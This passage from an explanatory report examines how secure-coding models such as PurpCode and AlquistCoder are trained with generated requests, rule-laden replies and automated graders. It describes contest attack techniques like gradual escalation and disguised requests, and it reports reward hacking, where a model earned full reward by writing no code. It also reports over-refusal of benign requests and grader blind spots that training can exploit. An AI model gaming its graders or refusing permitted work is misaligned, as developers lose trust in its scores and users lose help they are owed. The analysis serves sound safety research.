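The team also controlled variety differently from Kobza and colleagues. They accepted a new request only if its average similarity in meaning to the existing requests in its category was below 0.7. This encourages variety across the collection as a whole, but a duplicate can still pass. If a new request is identical to one existing request (a similarity of 1.0) and has a similarity of 0.5 to nine others, its average is 0.55 and it is accepted. A filter that compares requests in pairs would catch the duplicate.

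As the contest went on, Zeng and colleagues added requests based on their model's failures. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify the attacker's techniques in conversations where the model had produced vulnerable code. They grouped the resulting 983 techniques into seven clusters, such as gradual escalation and splitting a request across messages. Each new training conversation combined one technique from a real failure, two techniques from other clusters, and several software weaknesses.

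The results suggest that catalogues and failures contribute different things. A catalogue of weaknesses lists what an attacker might want but contains little about how the attacker might ask for it. Training on the first batch of data, which came from the catalogues, reduced the share of direct malicious requests that the model answered with Python code from 77.0% to 6.7%. The rate of vulnerable code on single requests fell from 27.8% to 14.4%. But on multi-turn conversations taken from the contest's failures, the rate rose slightly, from 42.2% to 46.6%. It fell to 22.2% only in the final system, whose training data included the mined failures and simulated escalating conversations. The extra data may not explain the whole improvement, because that system also combined two specialised models and its new training data came partly from the same contest rounds as the test.

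### Benign requests that resemble harmful ones

Each disallowed case needs a similar allowed one, so the developer also has to generate legitimate requests that share the vocabulary and form of the harmful ones. Zeng and colleagues took malicious requests and had a model find the smallest change of meaning that would make each one benign while keeping its structure fixed. A request to create ransomware might become a question about how such attacks work and how to limit the damage. Their data includes 5,469 benign requests paired with attacks in this way.

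In the ransomware example, the edited request asks for an explanation instead of a program, which is a real difference, but it also says the explanation is for education. If most of the benign versions mention education, the model could learn to treat the word as permission. An attacker can also claim an educational purpose, so it would be safer to leave stated purposes out of the edits or to include them in harmful requests too.

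Earlier turns of a conversation can also cause over-refusal. The Prague and Virginia teams both tested their models on benign requests that follow malicious ones. HokieTokie's starting model scored 98.3%, which fell to 71.1% after the first round of training and 59.3% after the second, then recovered to 96.6% in the final system. AlquistCoder's starting model refused none of the benign requests in its version of the test. The trained system refused 26.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 36.5% in the first version after preference training, but only 1.7% in the next. Kobza and colleagues had generated conversations to correct this fault, although their results do not isolate the effect of those conversations. HokieTokie's first batch of data already contained some examples meant to prevent over-refusal, so including a few is evidently not enough.

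PurpCode took a simpler approach. Its benign training requests are ordinary programming problems and basic security questions. They made up 12,000 of the 32,000 requests in the supervised stage and 57,000 of the 143,000 in reinforcement learning. PurpCode used XSCode's risky-sounding requests only for testing, yet its model refused few legitimate requests after reinforcement learning. Close pairs may therefore not be essential if the grader also penalises unnecessary refusals.

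### What the generated requests leave out

Suppose a web shop lets customers see each other's invoices by changing a number in the page address. The code is flawed only because invoices are supposed to be private, and an analyser that looks for general patterns cannot determine that. The CWE includes such flaws, so Rule2Code could generate an example from the documentation. But CodeGuru would find nothing wrong, and the pipeline would discard the snippet. The 16,799 snippets that Rule2Code lost at this step may therefore include many that break their rule in ways the analyser cannot detect. HokieTokie's categories for vulnerable code come from the analyser's own list, so its pipeline is unlikely to generate such an example.

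The data also reflects the habits of the model that generates it. For PurpCode, DeepSeek-R1 translated the old datasets, wrote the Rule2Code programs, turned flawed code into requests and selected the real conversations. The four sample requests for vulnerable code that Liu and colleagues publish all begin "Create a Python" and continue with a careful specification, whereas a real user may paste in an error message and ask what went wrong. Prompts can narrow the range further. One Rule2Code prompt concerns passwords stored or logged as plain text, and its five example snippets are all settings for the web framework Django that put an outdated password-scrambling method first. A model given these examples is likely to write another setting of the same kind.

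Generated attacks can also misrepresent real ones. AlquistCoder's input classifier, trained on generated requests, blocked 95% of the attacks from the team's own automated attacker but only 14.5% of the requests from rival teams during the contest. Kobza and colleagues argue that most of the requests the classifier let through deserved an answer, because they described ordinary programming tasks that a model could carry out securely. Even so, the automated attacker focused on openly malicious requests, while the human teams focused on vulnerable code.

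All three pipelines focus on Python, and most of their requests are for a single function or a short script, in conversations of at most about five turns. Coding agents now edit whole projects and run commands on live machines. An instruction to delete old accounts may be routine in a test database but destructive in a hospital's. To generate training requests for such work, a developer would have to generate the project, the machine and the user's permissions along with the request.

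## Generating replies that apply the rules

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a reply to each request, so the replies have to follow the policy. Writing them by hand would take detailed knowledge of dozens of software weaknesses and a lot of time, since PurpCode's supervised stage alone used 32,000 requests. Developers instead have a language model write the replies with the full rules in its prompt. They then delete most of the rules from the examples before training on them.

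A model asked for code that loads a YAML file may well write `yaml.load`. If the developer adds a paragraph to the prompt about unsafe loading, with a bad and a good example, the model will probably write `yaml.safe_load` and explain why. The developer saves the request and the reply but removes the paragraph. During training, the model has to produce the safe version without the paragraph, so it has to learn the rule. Researchers call this context distillation. The model can learn from its own replies because they are better when the rules are in its prompt.

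### From revised replies to reasoning about rules

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early relative of this method, developed at Anthropic. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers asked the model to identify what was harmful or illegal in its reply, and it answered that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might break the law. They then asked it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advised against the hacking. They could repeat the critique and rewrite several times, each time using a principle chosen at random from a list of roughly ten. Finally, they fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the last version of each reply.

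In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies and chose the one that better fitted a principle. Those choices trained a scoring model for reinforcement learning. People still labelled replies for helpfulness, but not for harm.

The list of principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels, which Bai and colleagues say nobody could feasibly summarise. But the supervised examples contain only requests and final replies, so a model trained on the wifi example learns to decline without being shown the principle or the critique behind the refusal. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that the method can reduce helpfulness and, in the small model Llama 3-8B, lead to model collapse, a breakdown that can follow training on model-written text.

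Bai and colleagues also found that revisions were less harmful when the model wrote a critique first than when it revised directly. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that keeps this kind of reasoning in the training data. OpenAI started with a reasoning model that it had trained without safety data. Such a model writes a chain of thought before answering. For each safety-related request, the company put the relevant part of its written specification in the system prompt and had the model reason about it and reply. A second model, which also had the specification, filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the system prompts and fine-tuned the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. Because the reasoning refers to the specification, the model learns what the rules are as well as how to apply them. OpenAI then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using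 the filtering model as the grader.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks which payment method would keep the police from tracing an adult website, and disguises the question by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet. The o1 model decodes the question in its chain of thought, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, recognises the disguise as a trick and refuses.

OpenAI argues that earlier methods made models work out the policy from labelled examples, which used data inefficiently and produced poor boundaries between allowed and disallowed requests. It reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while also refusing fewer harmless requests. This comparison does not isolate the method's effect, since o1 was also a stronger reasoner in general. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence that the supervised stage matters. In a preliminary experiment, they skipped it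 and went straight to reinforcement learning, which was ineffective because the starting model could not produce safety reasoning good enough to reinforce.

Later work has kept the basic method and varied the data. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) adds guidelines to unsafe requests and keeps only replies that refuse appropriately and whose reasoning clearly follows the guidelines. *STAR-1*, by Wang, Tu and colleagues, used only about 1,000 examples and improved the safety of reasoning models by an average of 40% across four benchmarks, with an average loss of 1.1% in reasoning ability. A small dataset may be enough to teach a general habit of checking requests against a policy. Secure coding probably needs more examples, because learning to load YAML safely does not teach a model how to store a password. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes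 unsafe behaviour to the base model, which suggests that the new training does not fully replace what the model learned before.

### The rules behind PurpCode's replies

Liu and colleagues adapted deliberative alignment to code and call their supervised stage "rule learning". By default, the model in training writes its own example replies, so PurpCode-32B did not learn by imitating a stronger model. Any improvement has to come from the rules in the prompt and the selection of good replies. They also used this stage on an 8-billion-parameter model for the Amazon contest and report that it doubled the model's safety against rival teams' attacks in one tournament.

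The model receives three kinds of rule when it writes replies: behavioural guidelines, which give the policy's steps for reaching a decision; lists of disallowed and allowed content; and coding hints, which describe the software weaknesses that the request is likely to lead to.

Liu and colleagues can choose the right hints because each security request comes from a snippet whose flaws the static analyser has already identified. A hint explains the weakness, usually with a bad and a good example, and may include the original snippet with the flagged line marked. In the published example, a user wants to pass incoming text to a system shell, and one hint covers the risk of command injection. The program also has to save an icon file, which the original code might leave open if writing to it failed, and the other hint covers this flaw. The user doesn't mention closing files, so a model without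 the hint could easily miss the second flaw.

The hints specify which weakness the model should look for, but the finished example reads as if the model found it unaided. PurpCode therefore has to learn to infer likely weaknesses from the request itself. It might also learn to name weaknesses more confidently than the request justifies, because the confidence in the examples came from the hints.

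Malicious requests do not start from flawed code, so for these the model has to rely on the behavioural guidelines and content lists. Rule learning uses 8,000 malicious requests, 12,000 code security requests, 8,000 ordinary programming problems and 4,000 basic security questions. The last two groups give the model practice in applying the same safety analysis to requests it should simply answer.

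### Reasoning, selection and fine-tuning

The instructions divide each reply into an intent analysis, a safety analysis and a proposed response. For the YAML request, the model would note in the intent analysis that the user wants to read a settings file and that nothing suggests deception. In the safety analysis, written in the first person, it would find no disallowed content in the request and no supplied code to audit, so it would plan its own code and review each part. Liu and colleagues want the model to cite CWE-20, improper input validation, in this reasoning and to choose `yaml.safe_load` over `yaml.load`. The model should also plan to close the file even if an error occurs. The proposed response contains the finished code.

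The model writes eight replies to each request. A static analyser, a set of tests or an LLM judge checks them, depending on the type of request, and the researchers keep one that passes. If none passes, the request adds nothing to the training data. Suppose each reply has probability p of passing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the eight passes is then

1 − (1 − p)⁸.

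If p is 10%, the chance is 57%, so the training data can include many requests that the model usually gets wrong. If p is 1%, the chance is about 8%, so most of the hardest requests drop out, even though the model may have most to learn from them. Liu and colleagues keep easy requests, where more than 70% of replies pass, in rule learning but leave them out of the later reinforcement learning.

The researchers then turn the selected reply into a training example, removing much of the prompt the model used to write it.

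| Material | In the prompt for writing replies | In the training example |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Yes |
| Lists of disallowed and allowed content | Yes | Yes, in a short system message |
| Definitions of malicious activity and requests | Yes | No |
| Steps for analysing the request | Yes | No |
| Coding hints | Yes | No |
| Reasoning and answer | No, the model writes them | Yes |

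OpenAI removes the whole system prompt at this point, whereas PurpCode keeps the content lists. The PurpCode model therefore has to rely on training for the analysis steps and secure-coding details, but it still has the general policy in its system message. A developer could edit the lists there without retraining, although the model might keep following the version it learned.

A published transcript suggests that PurpCode learned the steps. A user who claims to be a network engineer asks how to improve a program that collects sensor readings, mentioning only speed and connection handling. PurpCode-32B identifies the core task, looks for deception, checks the supplied code and plans a safe answer. It uses step names from the long instructions, such as "Safe Fulfillment Strategy", none of which appear in the short system message. It also flags that the program never validates the data it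 receives, and cites CWE-20. The model had also been through reinforcement learning by then, but the step names almost certainly came from rule learning.

The reasoning is less reliable than it looks. Liu and colleagues check whether the answer is acceptable, but not whether the analysis behind it is accurate. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* does filter the reasoning, but only for agreement with the guidelines. In another PurpCode transcript, a user asks for a program that runs snippets of code. The model proposes isolating the snippets with a library "like 'execute'", which is not in Python's standard library. In the sensor example, the model lists a fixed port number as a possible security risk. This objection is weak because devices need to know which port to connect to. A model trained on examples selected only by their answers can learn dubious arguments as well as sound ones.

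### When the user supplies flawed code

PurpCode's conflicting rules on repairing code matter most at this stage, when the model writes the replies it will learn from. The audit of supplied code requires an immediate refusal, but the final step allows help with the safe part. A model that refuses at the audit also skips the planning step, where it would have worked out a secure version.

The problem extends beyond requests for repairs. Suppose a developer only wants to add a line that records failed logins and has not noticed that the login function puts user input straight into a database query. Read literally, the audit blocks this request too, although the model could fix the query and add the line.

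The early refusal probably exists because of how attackers phrase their requests. Many of the security requests that Liu and colleagues generated include flawed code and are meant to make the model keep the flaw or add to it. The long instructions also forbid the model to repeat or refactor disallowed parts of the user's input. But a repaired function can leave out the flawed lines, so this rule does not require a refusal.

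The selection process does not resolve the conflict either. A static analyser has nothing to flag in a refusal without code, and it should also accept a properly repaired function. If the eight replies include both, either could become the training example, so PurpCode could learn to repair one login function and refuse to repair another that is nearly identical.

In the sensor transcript, the trained model does not follow the early-refusal rule. It finds several security problems in the user's code, including missing authentication and unvalidated data, then plans a safer design, which is more useful than refusing. The model may have learned this from example replies based on a loose reading of the instructions, or from reinforcement learning, which rewards secure code more than a refusal.

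The result depends on more than the rule's wording. After rule learning, the 32-billion-parameter model refused many more legitimate cybersecurity requests than before, while a 14-billion-parameter model trained with the same procedure refused slightly fewer.

A clearer instruction would have the model refuse if the user wants to preserve or exploit the flaw, and otherwise treat the flaw as something to correct. Because the rule is written down, a developer can find the conflict by reading it and fix it in a sentence or two. The developer would then have to generate new replies to the affected requests and retrain the model.

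### Better and worse replies in AlquistCoder

Kobza and colleagues also put rules in the prompt when generating replies for AlquistCoder, with a template for each family of requests. One template for benign requests requires the model to include all necessary imports, handle edge cases, explain the code, and write secure code even if the user asks for something else. The researchers set the sampling temperature to 0.2, compared with 1.0 for generating requests, because accuracy matters more than variety in replies. If the static analyser finds a flaw, Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses the analyser's report to repair the code. The researchers discard any reply that is still vulnerable. The process resembles Constitutional AI, but uses the analyser's report instead of the model's critique of itself.

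These replies may explain the code, but they contain no analysis of the request against a policy. Neither does the preference data that Kobza and colleagues used next. After supervised fine-tuning on 700,000 examples, their model still produced many vulnerabilities and complied with some malicious requests. They then trained it on 22,000 more examples, each with a preferred and a rejected reply to the same request. The main types of these examples include the following.

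| Situation | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| AlquistCoder wrote vulnerable code | Claude's secure code | AlquistCoder's code |
| Claude's first attempt was vulnerable | Claude's repaired code | Claude's first attempt |
| The user asks for malicious help | A refusal with a reason | Harmful help written by Mistral Large 2 |
| The user wants an edit to flawed Python code | The edit, with the flaw fixed | The edit, with the flaw left in |
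| The user wants flawed code translated into Python | A refusal | The translation |
| A harmless request follows a refused one | A helpful answer | Another refusal |

Kobza and colleagues give two reasons for adding this stage. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what to do but does not explicitly discourage bad replies. It also scores each word fragment as it comes, whereas a security flaw may become apparent only from the complete program. Their method, direct preference optimization, compares whole replies. For a request x, a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, training increases the quantity

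Δ = log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)].

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives reply y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability before preference training began. If the preferred reply becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, Δ rises from 0 to log 4.

The formula rewards every difference between the two replies, whether or not it matters for security. When Claude wrote the preferred reply and AlquistCoder the rejected one, the two may also differ in length, layout and variable names, so the model may learn some of Claude's style along with the secure choice. Claude's own code before and after repair probably makes a cleaner comparison, because the repair changes little besides the flaw. Kobza and colleagues still class these pairs as lower-impact, since AlquistCoder had not made the mistake itself. Localized preference optimization addresses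 the problem of irrelevant differences by concentrating training on the fragments that differ.

AlquistCoder's data teaches a model how to handle the request to record failed logins more clearly than PurpCode's instructions do. The preferred reply adds the logging line and fixes the query, while the rejected one adds the line and leaves the flaw. But if the developer asks for a flawed function to be translated from another language into Python, the preferred reply refuses on the grounds that the model is designed for Python, even though that is the language the developer wants. The model could have translated the function and fixed the flaw, as it does with edits.

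Translations may have been treated differently because rival teams used them as attacks during the contest. The pairs do not include that reason, so the model has to infer from examples when to fix and when to refuse. To change the policy on translations, a developer would have to find the relevant pairs, replace the preferred replies and train again. A developer who did not know about the inconsistency would have to discover it by comparing pairs or testing the model.

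## Grading replies against the rules

A written rule describes a good reply, but training requires a grade for each reply. A pass or fail is enough for rejection sampling. Reinforcement learning needs a numerical score, and the developer has to decide things the policy text can leave open before assigning one, such as whether a needless refusal is worse than a small security flaw.

### Yes-or-no questions with fitted weights

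OpenAI developed an early method of this kind, Rule-Based Rewards, for general chat assistants. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) started from a policy on erotic content, hate speech, self-harm and criminal advice, a category that includes requests for malware. For each type of request, the policy specifies whether the model should comply, refuse briefly, or decline with sympathy.

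Human annotators had been scoring replies from 1 to 7 under such policies, and they used their own judgment where the instructions had gaps. When users were suicidal, some annotators favoured replies that gave a US hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries. Language models graded less accurately when they had to apply a whole policy at once than when they answered one narrow question. Mu and colleagues therefore broke the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "states that it cannot comply" or "criticises the user".

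A grader model reads the request and the reply and estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Written rules then rank the possible combinations of true and false propositions. For a malware request, a brief, polite refusal ranks highest, a refusal that lectures the user ranks lower, and a reply containing malware ranks last. For a harmless request, any refusal ranks near the bottom.

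The total reward for a reply c to a request p is

R(p, c) = H(p, c) + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(p, c).

H is the score from an ordinary reward model, trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone. Each φᵢ is a probability from the grader, either for one proposition or for a class of reply such as "ideal", and wᵢ is its weight. There are 18 to 23 of these terms, depending on the kind of reply the policy calls for. The weights have to make the total reward agree with the ranking. For any pair in which reply a should rank above reply b, the fitting procedure reduces the loss

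max(0, 1 + R(p, b) − R(p, a)),

which is zero once a leads by at least one point.

Suppose the helpfulness model gives 3 points to working malware and 1 point to a polite refusal. The refusal should score higher but is 2 points behind, so the loss is 3. A weight of +2 on "states that it cannot comply" and −2 on "complies" would raise the refusal to 3 and lower the malware to 1, reducing the loss to zero.

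A language model wrote the replies used to fit the weights, four for each of about 6,700 requests. The researchers labelled only 518 replies by hand and used them to improve the grader's instructions. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop. A developer who no longer wants refusals to include an apology can edit the ranking and refit the weights, but must still retrain the model.

Mu and colleagues compared three large models and had human evaluators judge the replies. F1 combines two percentages a and b as 2ab/(a + b), so it is low if either one is low.

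| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Legitimate requests answered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-Based Rewards gave the best balance, but the model trained on human labels was the safest. F1 weights the two kinds of error equally, which may not suit a developer worried about malware. The safety figures also rest on few replies, because the test included only 70 requests that called for a brief refusal.

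The human labels had caused a worse problem in an earlier run, when the first model trained on them refused every legitimate request in the test set. Too few of the labelled comparisons marked a refusal as the worse reply to a harmless request, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues had to add such comparisons by hand before they could use the human labels as a baseline. Under Rule-Based Rewards, the model loses points whenever it refuses needlessly in training.

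The method depends on a capable grader. On the hand-labelled replies, the largest grader judged 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest only 43.8%, which is worse than chance. Models trained with smaller graders refused more legitimate requests.

### Grading the output instead of the request

Rule-Based Rewards first assign each request to a type, then grade the reply against the ideal for that type. This is awkward for dual-use requests, such as a request to check a server for a published flaw, because they have to be classed as either acceptable or unacceptable before anyone has seen the model's reply.

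OpenAI changed this with safe-completion training, which it introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025. The grader scores the content of the reply without first judging whether the user seems malicious. The more seriously a reply violates the safety policy, the more reward it loses. A reply that stays within the policy earns reward for being helpful, including indirectly, by explaining what the model won't provide and offering a safe alternative. GPT-5.5's reply takes this form when it declines to write an exploit for the React flaw and offers a version scanner.

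Graders who judge the output don't need to guess the user's motives, but someone still has to decide how much technical detail is too much. Saebo and colleagues' experts often disagreed about that.

### PurpCode's graders

Liu and colleagues also grade what the model writes, using a different grader for each kind of request.

| Grader | Requests it applies to | What a reply needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
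| CodeGuru, a static analyser | Secure coding | Code with no flaw of medium or higher severity |
| Malicious-assistance judge | Cyberattacks | No malicious code and no malicious explanation |
| Refusal judge | Basic security questions | A rating of "appropriate" |
| Test execution | Ordinary programming problems | Code that passes the problem's tests |
| Format check | All | Analysis before the answer, without long repeated strings |

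The malicious-assistance judge is a language model that sets one flag for malicious code, such as a working exploit, and another for explanations detailed enough to act on, such as instructions for a phishing campaign. If the judge flagged only code, a model could pass by describing an attack step by step in prose. The judge's instructions also state that common disclaimers such as "for educational purposes only" do not make malicious help acceptable.

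The refusal judge labels each reply as a refusal, irrelevant, unsafe or appropriate. Only appropriate replies pass, so a reply that changes the subject fails just as an open refusal does.

These instructions differ from the policy in PurpCode's system message. The policy bars code that "could enable" malicious activity, whereas the judge checks for code that "directly" enables it and for tools "primarily used" for it. The policy also bars explanations that include "identifying code vulnerabilities", but the judge must accept defensive concepts unless they give actionable malicious guidance. The policy's lists leave it unclear whether the administrator's log script is allowed, but the judge would almost certainly accept it. Reinforcement learning rewards replies that follow the judge's instructions, which may be one reason PurpCode refused fewer legitimate requests after this stage than the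 policy's broad wording would suggest.

### Why a refusal earns 0.8

Most of PurpCode's rewards are 1 for a reply that passes every relevant check and 0 for any other. This caused a problem in secure coding because a static analyser finds no flaws in a reply that contains no code. The model learned to get the full reward by writing none.

Liu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code and 0 for vulnerable code. They reward refusals because some coding requests should be refused, and because refusing is better than providing a vulnerable program.

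The algorithm that uses these rewards is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each request, the model writes a group of replies, and GRPO compares each reply with the rest of its group. A reply with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative ones less likely. Suppose a group of four contains a secure program, a refusal and two vulnerable programs. Their rewards are 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of about 0.456. The secure program's advantage is (1 − 0.45)/0.456, or about 1.21. The table lists the advantages for the rest of this group and for three other groups.

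| Replies in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, refusal, two vulnerable | 1, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.21, 0.77, −0.99, −0.99 |
| Secure, three refusals | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Vulnerable, three refusals | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
| Four refusals | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The same refusal can therefore become more likely if the model's other replies were vulnerable programs, or less likely if one of them was a secure program.

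In the second group, a refusal reward of 0.5 or 0.99 would produce the same advantages as 0.8, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between rewards. To maximise average reward, the model should attempt the code only if its chance of writing it securely is above 80%. But when one attempt appears among three refusals, its advantage is 1.73 if the code is secure and −1.73 if not, so GRPO favours attempting the code whenever that chance is above 50%.

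If all four replies are identical refusals, the model learns nothing from them. Each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, and the higher reward for secure code has no effect because no reply received it. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that always refuses a certain request therefore cannot learn to answer it from that request alone. It has to learn from other training, such as ordinary programming problems, where a refusal fails the tests. Zero advantages may also help explain why reinforcement learning did not work without the supervised stage.

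Groups with identical rewards also waste computing time. An earlier method, DAPO, draws batches of requests until it has enough with mixed results, then discards any surplus. Liu and colleagues instead adjust the size of the next batch and train on every request with mixed results. If they want 100 such requests and only half of the last batch had mixed results, they draw 200. Each training step took 611 seconds on average, compared with 694 under DAPO, which also discarded about 15% of the requests with mixed results.

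A reply to a secure-coding request can still earn full reward without doing what the user asked, because it only has to contain code in which the analyser finds no flaw. A program that only prints a greeting would score 1. The programming problems with tests discourage this in general, but they are separate requests. PurpCode-32B's score rose from 29.2% before training to 94.8% on CodeLMSec, which tests only security, but only from 40% to 48% on CWEval, where code must also work.

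### Where graders go wrong

Liu and colleagues defend their choice of CodeGuru by comparing it with CodeQL, GitHub's analyser. The two tools flagged similar shares of the code that four models wrote. CodeGuru's findings covered 11 of the 25 weaknesses MITRE ranked most dangerous in 2024, and CodeQL's covered four. These figures don't measure how often either tool is right, which would require an independent check of every program.

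One of Liu and colleagues' own examples shows why such a check matters. The user wants a function that prevents two copies of a program from running at once. OpenAI's o4-mini writes one that opens a file, locks it and keeps it open. CodeGuru reports a resource leak, and Liu and colleagues count the warning as correct. But closing the file would release the lock, so a successful run has to leave it open. The warning applies only when another copy already holds the lock and the function returns without closing the file.

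In another example, the user asks for a key made with SHA-1, an old method of condensing data into a short string. Claude Sonnet 4 uses SHA-1 as requested, and CodeGuru flags it as weak cryptography. SHA-1 is unsafe for digital signatures because an attacker can construct two documents that produce the same string. But the weakness may not matter if the key is only a label for looking up stored data.

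Occasional random grading errors slow training, but consistent ones teach the model something false. For example, a model that loses reward whenever it leaves a file open could learn to close the file even when doing so releases a lock the program still needs.

Language models make mistakes as judges too. CyberSecEval includes 1,000 requests for help with attack techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, and its original judge often counted a general explanation as assistance with an attack. Liu and colleagues replaced it with their own judge, which was reasonable because explaining what a botnet is doesn't help anyone build one. But all six models they compared scored at least 96.8% with the new judge, so the test no longer distinguishes between them.

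### What Amazon's annotators counted as a failure

The Amazon contest in which PurpCode's team competed used a different rule for malicious assistance. According to Sahai and colleagues, CodeGuru first checked each conversation for vulnerable Python code. If it found none, three cybersecurity experts labelled the conversation, and the majority decided. The organisers thought that judging whether each program was malicious would be tedious and error-prone, so they had the experts focus on the user's intent. If a request was explicitly malicious, or malicious in most contexts, any Python code in the response counted as a failure, even if the code itself was not malicious.

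PurpCode gives its judge the whole conversation but instructs it to evaluate only what the assistant wrote. Suppose a user asks for ransomware and the model replies with a Python script that backs up the user's files. Amazon's annotators would record a failure, while PurpCode's judge would probably pass the reply. Conversely, Amazon's guidelines list a request for Python code that logs keystrokes to a file as not malicious, so a working keylogger would be an acceptable answer. PurpCode's judge could flag it as a tool used mainly for attacks.

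Amazon's rule is easier to apply consistently, but it penalises the partial help that PurpCode's policy allows. A model that declines to write an attack but offers a defensive script breaks the rule because it has given code to a malicious requester. The guidelines also exclude penetration testing by security engineers from benign use, a simplification that suits a contest better than a product for professionals. Code in other languages did not count, so a model could answer a malicious request with a shell script and avoid the malicious-code label.

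To discourage blanket refusal, the organisers measured each system's utility relative to the original model and multiplied its defence rate by (utility/100)⁴. In the first tournament, one system defended successfully in 87.1% of conversations, but its utility of 74.66 cut its final score to 27.06. Another system defended successfully in only 50.3% but finished ahead because it lost no utility.

Because of these differences, a team's contest result can differ from the team's own safety score even on the same conversations. Liu and colleagues later tested PurpCode-32B on attacks from the contest, but they used their own judge for malicious assistance, so that result does not show how the model would have done under Amazon's rule.

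### Training and testing with the same grader

A model trained against a grader learns to write replies that the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. If the developer tests the model with the same grader, the test will miss those mistakes. For example, if the grader never marks a certain style of phishing instructions as harmful, training will not penalise the model for writing them, and the test will count them as safe.

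Several of PurpCode's results have this problem. CodeGuru supplied the reward for secure coding and also graded the model on CyberSecEval's secure-coding test and on the contest attacks. The malicious-assistance judge had the same instructions in training and testing, but the model applying them changed from Qwen2.5-32B to Llama-3.3-70B. A different model may avoid some of the first one's misreadings, but any gap in the instructions remains. PurpCode-32B was itself trained from Qwen2.5-32B, so the judge and the model it graded may have shared blind spots during training. Liu and colleagues also used their refusal judge on three over-refusal tests.

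CodeLMSec is better evidence because it uses CodeQL, which did not supply the training reward. PurpCode's large gain there suggests that it learned more than how to avoid CodeGuru's warnings. But the two analysers check for many of the same patterns, so the result is only weak evidence about flaws that neither can detect.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their automated tests, which reused the propositions from training. They checked the grader against their hand-labelled replies and had people evaluate the final models without knowing which model wrote each reply. The evaluators also ranked Rule-Based Rewards first. They were members of the research team who knew the policy well, so they could catch the grader's mistakes in applying the policy but were less likely to question the policy itself.

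### A grader trained to find vulnerabilities

The graders described so far follow fixed patterns or written instructions. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, instead trained a grader on labelled examples, as part of a system called SecCoderX. They argue against using static analysers in reinforcement learning because analysers cover a limited set of weaknesses and languages, they are slow, and many need a complete program that compiles, while a model in training often writes a single function.

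Slow checking is partly an engineering problem. Liu and colleagues found that CodeGuru spent much of its time starting up, so they put many replies into each run and checked thousands of snippets in under a minute. Coverage is harder to improve because someone has to write each new detector.

SecCoderX's grader is a model with 8 billion parameters. It first learned from 37,000 code samples, each with a label and GPT-4.1's explanation of why the code was or wasn't vulnerable. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matched the label. When it grades a reply, it also receives the CWE category to check. Wu and colleagues can supply the category because they generate each request from a known weakness. Checking for one named flaw is easier than searching for any flaw, and the category raised the grader's average F1 from 64.0 to 67.9. But a reply to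 a request about database injection could avoid the injection, store passwords in plain text and still be rewarded.

Across four test sets, the grader's F1 was slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged snippets that are vulnerable (59.4% for the grader), and recall, the share of vulnerable snippets that are flagged (81.2%). These scores are less impressive than they may look, because if half the snippets in a test are vulnerable, a grader that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7.

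Given 100 vulnerable and 100 secure snippets, a grader with SecCoderX's precision and recall would catch about 81 of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flag about 56 of the secure ones. Such a grader can still be useful for training, because secure code would pass about 44% of the time and vulnerable code about 19%, so over many replies secure code would receive more reward. Consistent errors are again the danger, since the model could learn to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms.

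Wu and colleagues also had to stop the model from earning rewards with empty or useless code. Writing tests for 24,000 varied requests would have cost too much, so they compare each reply with the one the model gave before security training. The reward is

r = f + v + l + v·l·(1 + s).

Here f is 1 if the code is in the required format and 0 otherwise, and v is 2 if the grader finds no vulnerability and 0 if it finds one. The length term l is 1 if the reply is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is 30–50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The similarity s, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the code's structure matches the original's.

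A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.8 = 7.6. The table compares the rewards for four replies under the two systems, assuming that the graders judge each correctly and that the last two replies have a similarity of 0.

| Reply to a secure-coding request | PurpCode | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|
| Secure program of normal length | 1 | 7.6 |
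| Vulnerable program of normal length | 0 | 2 |
| Very short program with no flaws | 1 | −3 |
| Refusal without code | 0.8 | −4 |

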